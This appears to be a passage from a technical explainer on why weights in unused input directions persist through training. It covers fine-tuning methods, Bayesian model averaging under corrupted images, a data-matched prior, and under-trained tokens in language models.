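*FACT* (2026) applies the same gradient argument to active fine-tuning, which selects the examples to fine-tune on, but describes the linear analysis as a simplification.

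Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, report a case in which probing followed by fine-tuning does not reach zero test error. The correct function is a sum of ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors. Pretraining has found all but one of them, and the network has one spare neuron with a tiny random weight vector. Probing changes the known neurons' output weights to compensate for the missing neuron. With ten known neurons, and leaving out the spare one, the best output weights are about 1.08 instead of 1.

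Their alternative trains the output weights much faster than the first layer throughout. Each neuron's direction then changes at a rate proportional to 1/‖wᵢ‖². If the spare neuron starts at length 0.01 and the others have length 1, this factor is 10,000 times larger for the spare neuron, so it can learn the missing feature before the others move noticeably. In the limit of an infinitely small spare neuron, a number of examples proportional to d is enough, however many features pretraining has found. The inputs vary in all d directions, so the pretrained features do receive gradient here, but they survive because they change slowly.

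The trade-off that Kumar and colleagues found between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy is not universal. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tested seven fine-tuning methods on a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images. Out-of-distribution accuracy closely tracked ordinary accuracy, but robustness to adversarial attacks did not. On Caltech-256, a dataset of object photographs, accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%. Because frozen weights don't change, they cannot cause this decline by themselves, but growing weights in later layers could amplify their effect.

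### Bayesian averaging keeps the prior

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled, where the likelihood is the probability that given weights assign to the training labels. The prediction is an average over networks drawn from the posterior. A method that needs less computation uses only the weights with the highest posterior probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a normal prior centred on zero, this amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights.

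In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov and colleagues show that the posterior over wᵢ⊥, the weight component perpendicular to the data, equals its prior if that prior is independent of the other weights. This is because the training outputs don't depend on wᵢ⊥, so neither does the likelihood. Every sampled network therefore has random weights in these directions, like the dead-pixel weights of an MNIST network trained without weight decay. The MAP estimate sets these weights to zero, as training with weight decay does if it converges.

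In a linear model, the random weights cancel when predictions are averaged over the posterior. The term w_⊥ · z averages to zero, so the Bayesian prediction equals the MAP prediction. A ReLU prevents this cancellation. If a neuron's input is 0 on the original image and a perturbation adds a random amount with standard deviation 2, the neuron's average output rises from 0 to 0.8.

### Corrupted images

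Izmailov and colleagues sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. They cite an earlier experiment in which a 20-layer Bayesian network was about five percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for MAP.

The next table gives percent accuracy on MNIST for a fully connected network with two hidden layers. (The paper labels the unaltered images CIFAR-10, apparently by mistake.) The mean-field method approximates the posterior by treating all weights as independent.

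| Test images | MAP | Bayesian average | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 22.3 | 68.9 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 34.8 | 47.7 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 3 per pixel, which gives it a length of about 84 over all 784 pixels and about 24 over the 65 dead pixels. With the paper's prior standard deviation of 0.1, the noise on the dead pixels shifts the input of each sampled neuron by about 2.4. Although random noise is an inefficient attack, the shift is this large because the noise is very strong and the prior's weights are nearly three times as large as standard initial weights.

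A more specific test added noise only along certain principal components of the training images. Noise along the 50 components with the least variance badly damaged the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP estimate. Along the 50 with the most variance, the two were similarly robust. The frozen-prior explanation predicts this pattern, but the stripe result shows that the explanation does not account for every kind of corruption.

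The mean-field method avoids part of the problem because it uses a crude approximation that treats the weights as independent. If two pixels are always equal, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. The method can keep the sum narrow only by narrowing both weights' distributions, which also narrows the difference. A dead pixel creates no such conflict, and the method reproduces the prior exactly for its weight.

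Scarce data have a similar effect on ordinary test images. With 50 training images, the Bayesian network reached 53.4% accuracy and the MAP estimate 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

### A prior matched to the data

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov that has low variance in directions where the data vary little. Along a principal direction of the data with variance λ, the prior variance of the first-layer weights is aλ + ε, where a sets the scale and ε is a small positive constant. For convolutional networks, they calculate the variances from image patches instead of whole images.

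On MNIST with Gaussian noise, EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian network from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little against brightness and fog, which shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel shifts a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights, so Izmailov and colleagues added a second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. The second prior improved accuracy under both corruptions.

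EmpCov also discourages using features that vary little but are informative. In the earlier example of birds and insects, the beak feature has a hundredth of the wing feature's variance, so for small ε the beak weight's prior standard deviation is a tenth of the wing weight's. But separating all the animals requires a much larger weight on the beak.

### Why a prior is not an initialization

The parallel with initialization is exact for the orthogonal weights. If many networks start from independent normal weights with standard deviation β and train by gradient descent without weight decay, their wᵢ⊥ have the same distribution as in the posterior under a normal prior with standard deviation β. Averaging such networks would not remove their off-manifold sensitivity. Izmailov and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks that were more robust than the Bayesian average, but they trained those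 networks with weight decay, which shrinks the orthogonal component in each one.

Narrowing the prior also discourages large weights inside P that the data support, because a prior affects the posterior in every direction. A smaller β has no lasting effect there in a linear model with squared loss, because training reaches the same w* from any start. A sampler that runs long enough produces samples that don't depend on where it began, but unpenalized gradient descent never changes the part of its starting weights orthogonal to P.

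Izmailov and colleagues also tested initialization directly by training a fully connected network on MNIST without regularization, drawing the initial weights uniformly between −b and b, for b from 0.001 to 1. Smaller values of b gave better accuracy under most corruptions. At b = 1, the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.58, 16 times the usual 1/28. With ordinary small initial weights, removing the regularization did little harm overall. The experiment doesn't isolate the orthogonal component, since b can also affect what the network learns inside P.

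### Tokens that never occur in training

Language models have an exact counterpart to the dead pixel. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that token's position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix picks out one row, the token's embedding. If a token never occurs in training, its position is always zero, so its embedding receives no gradient through the input.

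Such tokens exist because developers often train the tokenizer and the model on different text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for them in a wide range of models. How training changes an unseen token's embedding depends on weight decay and on whether the model has tied embeddings, which means it reuses the input embedding matrix to score possible next tokens.

| Model | Embeddings | Weight decay on embeddings | Input embedding of an unseen token |
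|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo v1 | Separate | None | Keeps its initial value |
| GPT-NeoX and Pythia | Separate | Only on weights used in the current step | Keeps its initial value |
| OLMo v1.7 | Separate | On all embeddings | Shrinks towards zero |
| GPT-2 and Gemma | Tied | Any | Changes through its role in the output |

With tied embeddings, the conservation proof fails because the same weights are also used at the output. At every step, training lowers the score of every token except the correct next one, so the row of a token that never occurs keeps moving away from the model's typical output vector. Unseen tokens all receive similar updates, so their rows come to share a direction, which Land and Bartolo use to identify them. In models with separate embeddings, Land and Bartolo look for unusually short input embeddings instead.

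Rare tokens resemble low-variance directions because the average squared component of the inputs along a token's position equals the token's frequency. In OLMo v1.7, the length of a token's input embedding correlated strongly with how often the token appeared in training, over ten orders of magnitude.

Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They confirmed 10 of 993 candidates in GPT-NeoX 20B, 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 of 2,966 in Qwen1.5 32B. GPT-NeoX 20B's tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset. Such tokens can cause garbled or invented output and may help attackers get around a model's safeguards.

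Weight decay helps less with token embeddings than with images. When it removes the weights on a dead pixel, the network ignores that pixel and can still classify the image from the others. But a token's embedding is the only information the model receives about that token, so an embedding near zero is as uninformative as a random one. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to its embeddings, yet Land and Bartolo confirmed 178 of its 993 candidate tokens as under-trained.
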